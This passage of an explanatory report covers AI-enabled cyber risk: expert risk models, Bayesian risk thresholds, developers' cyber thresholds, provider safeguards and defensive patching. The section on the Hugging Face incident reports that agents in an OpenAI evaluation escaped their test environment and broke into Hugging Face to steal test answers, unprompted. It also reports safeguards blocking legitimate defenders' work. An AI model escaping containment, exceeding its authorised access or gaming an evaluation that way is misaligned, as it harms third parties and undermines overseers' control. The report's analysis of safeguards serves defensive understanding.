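Mistakes in the four estimates multiply as well. If each estimate could be half or twice the true value, the true figure behind the $200 million could, in the worst case, be as low as $12.5 million or as high as $3.2 billion. Independent mistakes would partly cancel, so the typical error would be closer to a factor of four, giving a range of $50 million to $800 million. The states' $288 million is well inside that range, so we can't tell from this example which actor does more harm unless the estimates are fairly accurate.

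An average can also make the risk of a rare disaster hard to see. Suppose one in every 1,000 successful state attacks shut down a power grid and cost $10 billion. With 14.4 successes a year, the yearly chance of such an attack would be about 1.4%, but it would add roughly $144 million to the expected annual harm. Ten years would pass without one 87% of the time, so its absence over a decade would be poor evidence that the risk was small.

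The harm from espionage is hard to measure in money. If spies copied a foreign minister's medical file and their government used it in a negotiation, the hospital could add up the cost of its investigation, but nobody could say how much the minister's government had lost.

### The nine risk models

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues used the same four quantities to build nine models of AI-enabled attacks. They rated the attackers on RAND's scale, which runs from amateurs at OC1 to the strongest states at OC5.

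| Actor | Target | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, such as a false payment request from a colleague |
| OC2 | The same | Bought passwords, followed by data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | The same | Deceptive messages and password-stealing malware, used to gain access that can be sold |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic |
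| OC3 | Small companies | A flaw in a system open to the internet, followed by ransomware and a threat to publish files |
| OC3 | Large companies | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Moving from the office network to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | The same |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states, such as defence companies | Malware that keeps changing its form, used to steal secrets |

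The two ransomware models differ only in the size of the victim, as do the two infrastructure models. Each pair tests whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This kept the work manageable, but AI could make some of those combinations realistic, and that change would not show up in the nine models.

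#### From steps to yearly losses

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the risk without AI, using incident data and case studies, much of it from before attackers widely used AI. They divided the attack into ATT&CK tactics and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every tactic in the model.

This assumption makes the hardest step very important. In an invented example, an attacker with a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 10% chance at a fifth succeeds about 6.6% of the time. An AI that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to only 10%, while one that raised the chance at the hard step to 30% would bring it to almost 20%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption ignores partial success, such as when a ransom gang steals a hospital's files but fails to lock them.

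To connect AI's test scores with real attacks, the researchers then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The estimators judged how the four quantities would change as AI became able to solve harder problems.

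Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, so the estimators had to guess this from its technical ability. This makes the evidence especially weak for the OC1 scenario, which relies mainly on deception.

#### Human and simulated experts

Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario in a Delphi study, which had two rounds with a discussion of their disagreements in between. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

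The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the losses than about the chances of success. This is partly because a chance can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The experts also disagreed more about the effects of AI that could solve the harder benchmark problems, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

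The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for the chances of success, but often showed smaller increases in the other quantities. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap widened for more capable AI. Their estimates were also more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. If the human experts were more accurate, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts probably understate the added risk.

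#### Results

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. They had picked scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers, so this proportion can't be generalized to all attacks. The two scenarios that showed no increase may be more surprising.

In the risk models, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, so the large advantage for low-skilled actors in the worked example is one possible result rather than a general rule. In trials with volunteers, novices tended to gain more, but those trials measured progress on set tasks, while the risk models also include the number of attackers and the damage they do.

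AI raised both the number of attacks and their effectiveness, in proportions that varied between scenarios, and no single quantity explained most of the increase in risk. Among the ATT&CK tactics, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage, although its effect on each varied a lot.

The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree and improve the estimates. The numbers are also dated, since the best BountyBench score the researchers cite is 12.5% and models have improved a lot since then. The researchers also estimated the risk from AI that could reliably solve every problem in both benchmarks, and those estimates were considerably higher. This second set is probably a better guide to the AI of late 2026.

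### Thresholds based on Bayesian networks

A company could use such estimates to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked uncertain quantities, in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Murray and colleagues also used one to combine their estimates.

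Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise existing thresholds because many rely on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They want numerical thresholds, so that a company can tell when it is approaching one. In a case study of phishing, they break AI's effect into measurable factors, such as how realistic the messages are and how well they are tailored to the recipient. They also consider AI tools that detect phishing messages.

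A small invented network shows how this could work. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model greatly helps phishers. If it does, the chance of a major theft of hospital records in the next year is 40%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of a theft is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

The company then runs a trial in which hospital staff receive harmless test messages written by the model. Such a trial would give a worrying result 80% of the time if the model greatly helps phishers, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The result is worrying, so the chance that the model greatly helps rises from 30% to

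(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The chance of a theft rises with it, from 19% to about 29%. If the company had set its limit at 25%, it would now have to act. Suppose hospitals then install a filter that cuts the 40% to 20%. The overall chance falls to about 16%, below the limit, although the model is as capable as before. A threshold based only on a benchmark score would not reflect this change.

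The method also makes disagreements more specific. For example, a critic can dispute the 40% and see how much a different figure would change the result. Choosing the 25% limit still requires a judgement about how much harm to accept, and Jackson and colleagues do not offer a definitive threshold.

Bayesian networks should work better for common attacks than for rare ones. Phishing happens every day, so analysts can soon correct a bad estimate. A state might attack a power grid once in several decades, and until then the estimate would depend mostly on the experts' first guess.

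### Thresholds currently in force

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer says extra precautions are needed. Developers still define their cyber thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum says clear cyber thresholds are hard to write because new flaws keep appearing while others are repaired, and because an ability that is advanced today may later be routine for defenders.

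OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and the company said in August 2026 that it would develop it further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. None of the cyber thresholds in these documents names an actor, so the third column of the table is an inference from their wording.

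| Developer and level | What the model can do | Actor it seems to fit | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Criminal groups and others who are short of labour | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Anyone with access, or the model itself | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
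| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Any actor | A documented safety argument and internal review before outside release, plus a recommended level of protection against theft |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its table | None | No cyber-specific step |

#### OpenAI

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing one at the Critical level. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

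Finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems has been work for well-funded specialists, but a model at the Critical level could do it for an ordinary user who gives it only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a case with no malicious user, in which the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. The Medicare breach was a small example.

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. The company announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It moved testing into isolated environments, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

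OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly because agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring, one of the company's precautions, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The rating changed the conditions of the release, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

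The evidence for the rating came from benchmarks and expert tests. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones. This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. The tests mostly measured the chance of success, which is one quantity in the risk formula. They did not measure how many people would use Astra to attack or how much damage they would do.

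#### Google

Google's threshold is the closest to the risk formula because it refers to expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. It could cover both a small gain for states and a large gain for beginners. But the definition contains no figure for "severe", so outsiders will find it hard to predict which models will reach the threshold. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more specific because it refers to actors with low to medium resources.

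Google considers who might steal a model when deciding how well to protect it. For models that reach the cyber threshold, it recommends RAND's second security level, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but thinks stronger security would probably slow innovation too much to be justified, because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage. This relies heavily on defenders, since Google could not monitor a stolen copy or ban its users.

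Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, Google's cyber threshold requires safeguards against misuse only when people outside the company will use the model. Google can still develop and use the model internally without these safeguards, though the security recommendation still applies.

#### Anthropic

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research. An earlier version, 2.2, did describe a cyber capability, and Jackson and colleagues quote its wording about greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks. They also note that Anthropic sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers in a separate compliance document.

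A company can take precautions without a cyber threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. But a published threshold lets outsiders check whether the company did what it said it would. Without one, they have to rely on the company's judgement about each model.

The policy's biological and chemical thresholds show how a developer could take the type of actor into account. One concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and another concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists. A developer could set similar cyber thresholds, one for a model that lets a beginner shut down a hospital and another for a model that gives a state an attack its own experts could not have built.

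Some companies already specify a type of actor in their cyber thresholds. In Jackson and colleagues' comparison, Amazon's threshold describes a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of attacks, and one of Microsoft's describes actors with low to medium skill. Such thresholds are easier to test because a company can recruit people who fit the description for an uplift trial. But a threshold that covers only these actors would exclude the states in the worked example, which account for $168 million of added harm.

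#### When competitors have the same capability

A developer's response to a threshold can also depend on other companies' models. When Google assesses the risk of a release, it may consider whether an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. If so, Google's release probably adds little risk.

That reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail for the industry as a whole. If five companies had equally capable models, each could say its own release added almost nothing once the others were available, even though the five together had caused all the added harm. The reasoning also weakens thresholds over time, because open-weight models have recently matched leading closed models on cyber tasks within months.

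Anthropic changed its policy because of a similar problem. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate precautions in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which companies must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

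## Safeguards run by model providers

A developer whose model reaches a cyber threshold usually responds with several safeguards, because each one reveals only part of what a user is doing. The model may refuse a request, a separate program may block it, and staff may later ban the account. Providers also check who their users are and reserve some abilities, or whole models, for approved users. Trained refusals are part of the model, so a private copy of an open-weight model keeps them until someone removes them. The other safeguards don't work on a private copy, because they require the provider to control access to the model.

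### Refusals and automatic blocking

A trained refusal comes from the model itself and is normally based only on the conversation. The model can still offer some help when it refuses. In OpenAI's example using GPT-5.5, the default model declines to write an attack on a known flaw but offers a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. An approved security professional who makes the same request gets a working demonstration of the attack.

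A refusal will often stop curious students, who have no other way to do the work. It only delays people who are willing to keep trying or can use another model, as Aur0ra's hackers showed. Refusals are usually a modest inconvenience to honest users because they can explain what they need, but explaining takes time and may not work.

Automatic blocking relies on classifiers, separate programs that check what passes between the user and the model. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the activities it blocked on its Opus and Sonnet models into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have almost no defensive purpose, and users could not get them unblocked through the ordinary application process. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw, also have legitimate purposes, so approved users could get them unblocked.

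Safeguards may send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Lawfare explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, and that cybersecurity requests to Fable went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users could continue working, but without the strongest model's abilities.

Blocking stops most ordinary users and makes a provider's best models less useful to everyone else, but skilled attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious cyber activity on Fable by the end of August, which is consistent with the model's stricter safeguards discouraging attackers. This is weak evidence because Fable had been public for about three months at most.

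Blocking can also interrupt harmless work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The request was blocked for apparently violating Anthropic's usage policy. By October, Anthropic described the cyber safeguards on its general models as conservative and said that they blocked most cyber work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anyone can still use those models to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts.

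### Why dual-use requests are hard to judge

A classifier cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender by their words alone if both send the same request. The provider also needs to know who owns the target and whether the owner has agreed to a test. A user can easily claim permission, but checking the claim would mean identifying the owner, contacting them and confirming the terms, perhaps thousands of times a day. False claims of permission often succeeded in the logs that researchers have recovered from attackers.

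Even when the requests differ enough for a classifier to be fairly accurate, most of its blocks may hit honest people. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its classifier blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. That makes 900 correct blocks and 4,950 mistaken ones, so about 85% of the blocks affect legitimate users. (All the numbers are invented.)

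Checking users in advance can help more than slightly improving the classifier. If the provider approves the professionals who send 80% of the legitimate requests and exempts them from these blocks, mistaken blocks fall from 4,950 to 990, while the classifier still stops 900 attacks. The provider could then be stricter with everyone else. This works only if few attackers get approved, because an approved attacker faces fewer blocks too.

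In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-class model's cyber abilities. It said making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. The safeguards on Fable 5, released that month, largely sacrificed precision by blocking dual-use cyber work.

### Monitoring and account bans

Monitoring an account's activity across sessions, over days or weeks, can expose a campaign like GTG-1002's, whose operators divided their attacks into small jobs that looked routine. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous AI actions, including changes of direction that the AI chooses. They also found that 80% of the 832 banned accounts had misused Claude Code, but that its users posed no more risk than those who used the chat service or the API. A provider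 therefore has to monitor all three.

The more sessions an attacker runs, the easier the attacker is to notice. If each session had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 63% over 100 sessions and more than 99% over 500. The student's single evening would almost certainly go unnoticed. But alarms help only if someone acts on them. The OALABS attacker's logs contained ten policy violations, and he still broke into at least 14 companies.

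Monitoring is most useful against criminals and spies who rely on one provider for a long campaign, though it often detects them too late to prevent the first break-in. It may also help when an innocent user's agent goes too far, because the agent's actions can look suspicious even if the user's request did not.

Provider safeguards reduce legitimate users' privacy because the provider normally has to keep their data. Many companies do not want another business to store descriptions of flaws they have not yet fixed. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

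In late October, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its scheme for defenders, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that some members feared they would be training models to compete with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the collected data only to prevent abuse.

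Providers ban accounts based on what their other safeguards have revealed. A ban usually stops an ordinary user but only delays attackers who can get another account. A mistaken ban can leave a security team without its tools during an attack, and banning a stolen API key also cuts off the key's owner.

### Identity checks

An identity check shows who is applying for access but little about what they intend to do. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide to its trusted access scheme, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

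Identity checks deter people who do not want their name attached to an attack. They also make it harder for banned users to return, since a passport is harder to replace than an email address. They are less effective against a state, which can have an employee verify with a genuine passport.

Criminals can avoid the check by stealing an account that has already passed it, so Anthropic also sets rules for account security. Until 15 December 2026, API keys used with its lowest tier must expire within seven days. After that date, the tier will not allow API keys and will require a login method that resists fake login pages. Under the seven-day limit, the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have lost it within a week, though they might have been able to steal its replacement.

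Legitimate users have to hand over personal documents, and some will not have the right ones. Small organisations may also have to change how their staff and software log in, which could be difficult for a small hospital.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Trusted access combines identity checks with evidence that the applicant does security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. They cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and are open only to paying customers.

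| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real | No default limit on users; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is attacking systems with permission | Authorised intrusion tests and the development of attack tools | Up to 75 users; the target is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
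| Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | High-risk tests of critical systems and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; no target time, and the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier still prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. All tiers also prohibit any request in which the user states a malicious intent, but few competent attackers will do so. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still mistakenly block some requests from approved users.

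The program deals with the problem of permission by checking the organisation instead of each job. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or with public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic will rarely be able to check that confirmation for a particular test, but a firm risks far more by lying than an anonymous user does, because it can lose its access and damage its reputation if caught.

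This should exclude most ordinary users and many lone operators. It will not catch a qualified tester who also commits crimes, and a state could set up a front company and wait a year. The company would still have to produce convincing work and accept more monitoring, which may be too risky for a secret operation.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives several reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers whether the organisation could be forced to share its access and whether the abilities might be passed on to others. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria address the risk that contractors could work for state operators, but they can also exclude honest companies because of where they are based or whom they serve.

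Approval for Defense Access normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the program for clients. Its staff may then do the work with Claude, but the clients receive only the finished results. The hypothetical hospital could apply for Defense Access itself, or hire a firm approved for client work and not have to meet the program's requirements.

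### OpenAI's trusted access scheme

According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI opened its scheme to a wider group in April 2026, when Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI added tiers that unlocked more abilities for users who passed stricter checks. Those in the highest tier could use a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

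The scheme now has at least two branches. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders models for finding and repairing flaws, and Daybreak Red gives approved customers more advanced or unreleased models for testing systems by attacking them. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, and Johnson says they would come from Daybreak Red.

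These customers face additional identity and account security requirements. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk, and OpenAI monitors it for rule-breaking. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to block work outside the authorised scope. The company also trained the model on a simulated version of the Hugging Face incident, described below, to make it better at staying within limits on what it may access. This training addresses a danger that identity checks can't, because an honest, approved tester's agent may still stray into someone else's network.

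Governments use the scheme too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month to help protect its networks. Both companies therefore have to decide which states to trust, and those decisions depend on politics as well as technical evidence.

### Holding back the strongest models

A provider can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations responsible for critical software. This was meant to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained similar models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Existing members are now moving to the Specialized Access tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*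 (2026).

Holding back a model requires no judgement about individual requests and stops every type of actor from using it, unless they steal the model or an approved account. But the advantage is temporary. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests about five months after its release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited "defender's window" before advanced attack abilities become widely available. The delay protects an organisation only if someone finds and repairs its flaws in time.

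Defenders outside the chosen group lose out in the meantime. They objected strongly in June, when the US government, rather than a provider, restricted access. It banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

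Since August, Anthropic has also tried a compromise in which people receive a model's results but cannot instruct it. For example, its Claude Security product can scan a customer's code with Mythos 5 and suggest repairs, which a person must approve. Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The compromise should help organisations that only want their software repaired. It is less useful to an incident responder, who must ask new questions as the evidence changes.

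### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, safeguards blocked a company that was trying to investigate an attack in progress. The attackers were AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype could carry out difficult attacks. It had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk work in order to find the limits of the models' ability.

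The test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The agents got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that connected it to the outside. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, though no one had told them to attack the company, broke into its systems and took answers from a live database.

Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it began investigating the attack. Its security team asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs, which contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

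The team then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events on its own machines. This took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the logs did not have to leave the company.

The incident quickly became part of the argument over safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company's business is built around open models, but his team had just experienced the problem.

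The case is strong evidence against blocking log analysis just because the logs contain attack commands. It doesn't support removing limits on building new attacks, which is a different task. The attack came from models whose safeguards OpenAI had deliberately weakened. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than Sacks, writing that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

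OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme and encouraging other defenders to apply. It also promised to contain and monitor its own tests better. Anthropic did not mention the incident in its August announcement, but it promised to block vetted defenders less often. Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis.

Both schemes mainly help organisations that enrol before they need them. A company that applied to Anthropic after discovering an attack might wait two days for a decision, while Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. Approval also doesn't solve the problem of confidential data, because Anthropic's program normally requires data retention. Large organisations may therefore want a private model as a backup, though a small hospital probably couldn't run one.

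### How well each layer works against each actor

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to an actor who is attacking deliberately and wants to use a provider's closed model.

| Layer | Ordinary user | Lone operator | Criminal group | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Often stops: cannot do the work alone | Delays: can keep trying or change models | Delays: can do some of the work by hand | Little effect: has its own specialists and tools |
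| Automatic blocking | Usually stops: has no other set-up ready | Delays: can move to a model with weaker safeguards | Delays: has several sources of access | Delays slightly: can use private models |
| Monitoring across sessions | Little effect on a single attempt: leaves too short a record | Often exposes: a long campaign creates a pattern | Exposes some activity: stolen keys mix it with the owner's | Exposes some activity: can divide work among providers |
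| Account bans | Usually stops: has one account and little reason to replace it | Delays: has to find another account | Delays: can steal or buy more accounts | Delays slightly: can prepare spare accounts |
| Identity checks | Usually stops: does not want their name on an attack | Often stops: has to risk exposure or steal an approved account | Delays: already steals accounts | Little effect: can supply real people and documents |
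| Trusted access | Stops: has no record of security work | Usually stops: few can show suitable credentials | Delays: has to deceive or break into an approved organisation | Delays: can build a front company, but risks exposure |
| Holding back the strongest models | Stops until a similar model is public: has no other route | Stops until a similar model is public: cannot build one | Delays: may try to steal access first | Delays: may steal access or develop its own model |

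## Defences for targeted organisations and governments

A model provider's safeguards can't protect an organisation from an attacker who runs a private model. The organisation can still protect its own systems, and rarely needs a new kind of defence. None of the operations in the cyber cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices, services exposed to the internet, deceptive messages and well-known mistakes in websites.

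Even attackers with better tools exploited these weaknesses. GTG-10007, the group that included two students, had its own stock of unknown flaws but entered some networks through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels. CSIS cites figures showing that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weak control of accounts and logins played a part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. State-linked hackers also often exploit flaws that already have a fix, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose annual review is described in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

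### Why basic security still works

If the hospital has fixed the publicly known flaws in its website and requires more than a password to log in, the curious student's agent may find nothing, and the student won't know what else to suggest. An opportunistic criminal may be able to think of something else to try, but has little reason to when another victim would do just as well.

Now that agents are cheap, basic security may no longer make an attack on a shop unprofitable, but it still reduces the number of break-ins. If better security had cut the Cairn attacker's success rate from about 8% to 1%, the shops would have suffered only an eighth as many break-ins. Each breach would have cost the attacker about $400 in model use instead of $50, but robbing a shop whose data would sell for $2,000 would still have been profitable.

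Obscurity protects organisations less than it did. In the past, few attackers spent time learning a small organisation's unusual set-up. But Anthropic says AI makes unfamiliar systems easy to understand, so anything connected to the internet is a potential target.

### Patching in days instead of weeks

Many organisations were slow to patch software flaws even before attackers had capable agents. Verizon's 2026 breach report, cited by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, found that organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. CSIS says attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its announcement. If they have a working attack after two days, an organisation that patches on day 43 has been exposed for 41 days.

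On 10 June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of America's civilian government networks, shortened its deadlines for dealing with security flaws. Federal agencies now have three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers are using AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Previously, most deadlines for flaws that attackers were already using were two to three weeks.

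CISA also changed how agencies decide what to fix first. They used to rely heavily on severity scores, which rate how bad a flaw could be in general, but must now prioritise by real-world risk (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies consider whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Depending on the answers, an agency must fix the flaw within three, 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). If the hospital followed these rules, it would have three days to fix a flaw in its public booking system that attackers were exploiting automatically. It would probably have longer to fix the same flaw on a machine with no internet connection.

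Agencies sometimes have to act before anyone knows how serious a problem is. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

CISA's directive doesn't bind hospitals or shops, but British advice to all organisations is similar. The NCSC recommends installing updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It also recommends starting with systems that face the internet and working inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The safety exception is important in a hospital, where a faulty update to the booking system might disrupt appointments for a morning, but one to a patient monitor could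 injure someone. The hospital can separate the monitors from the rest of its network while it tests the update.

The number of patches may be harder to manage than the deadlines. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, Martin reports. A hospital with two technicians can't assess updates at that rate and will have to let most of them install automatically. British officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation by November, so the case for patching so quickly rests partly on a forecast. But organisations can't wait for proof before they start to change, because the change can take months. CISA gave federal agencies 180 days to adopt its new system fully.

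### Which measures to put first

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in an April speech that ransomware and other criminal threats are the most common risk to British organisations, while states are directly or indirectly behind most of the most serious incidents (Tabahriti, 2026). The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). A small shop should therefore prepare for criminals first, while a power company has to prepare for both criminals and states.

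| Attacker | Measures to put first | Why they suit this attacker | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Patching; taking unnecessary services off the internet; limits on what customers' accounts can change | The user can't help an agent that gets stuck | An agent may find an unknown flaw by itself |
| Lone operator or criminal group | Strong login checks; patching; limited access rights; protected backups | More attempts fail, and one stolen password opens less | A thief can still threaten to publish stolen files |
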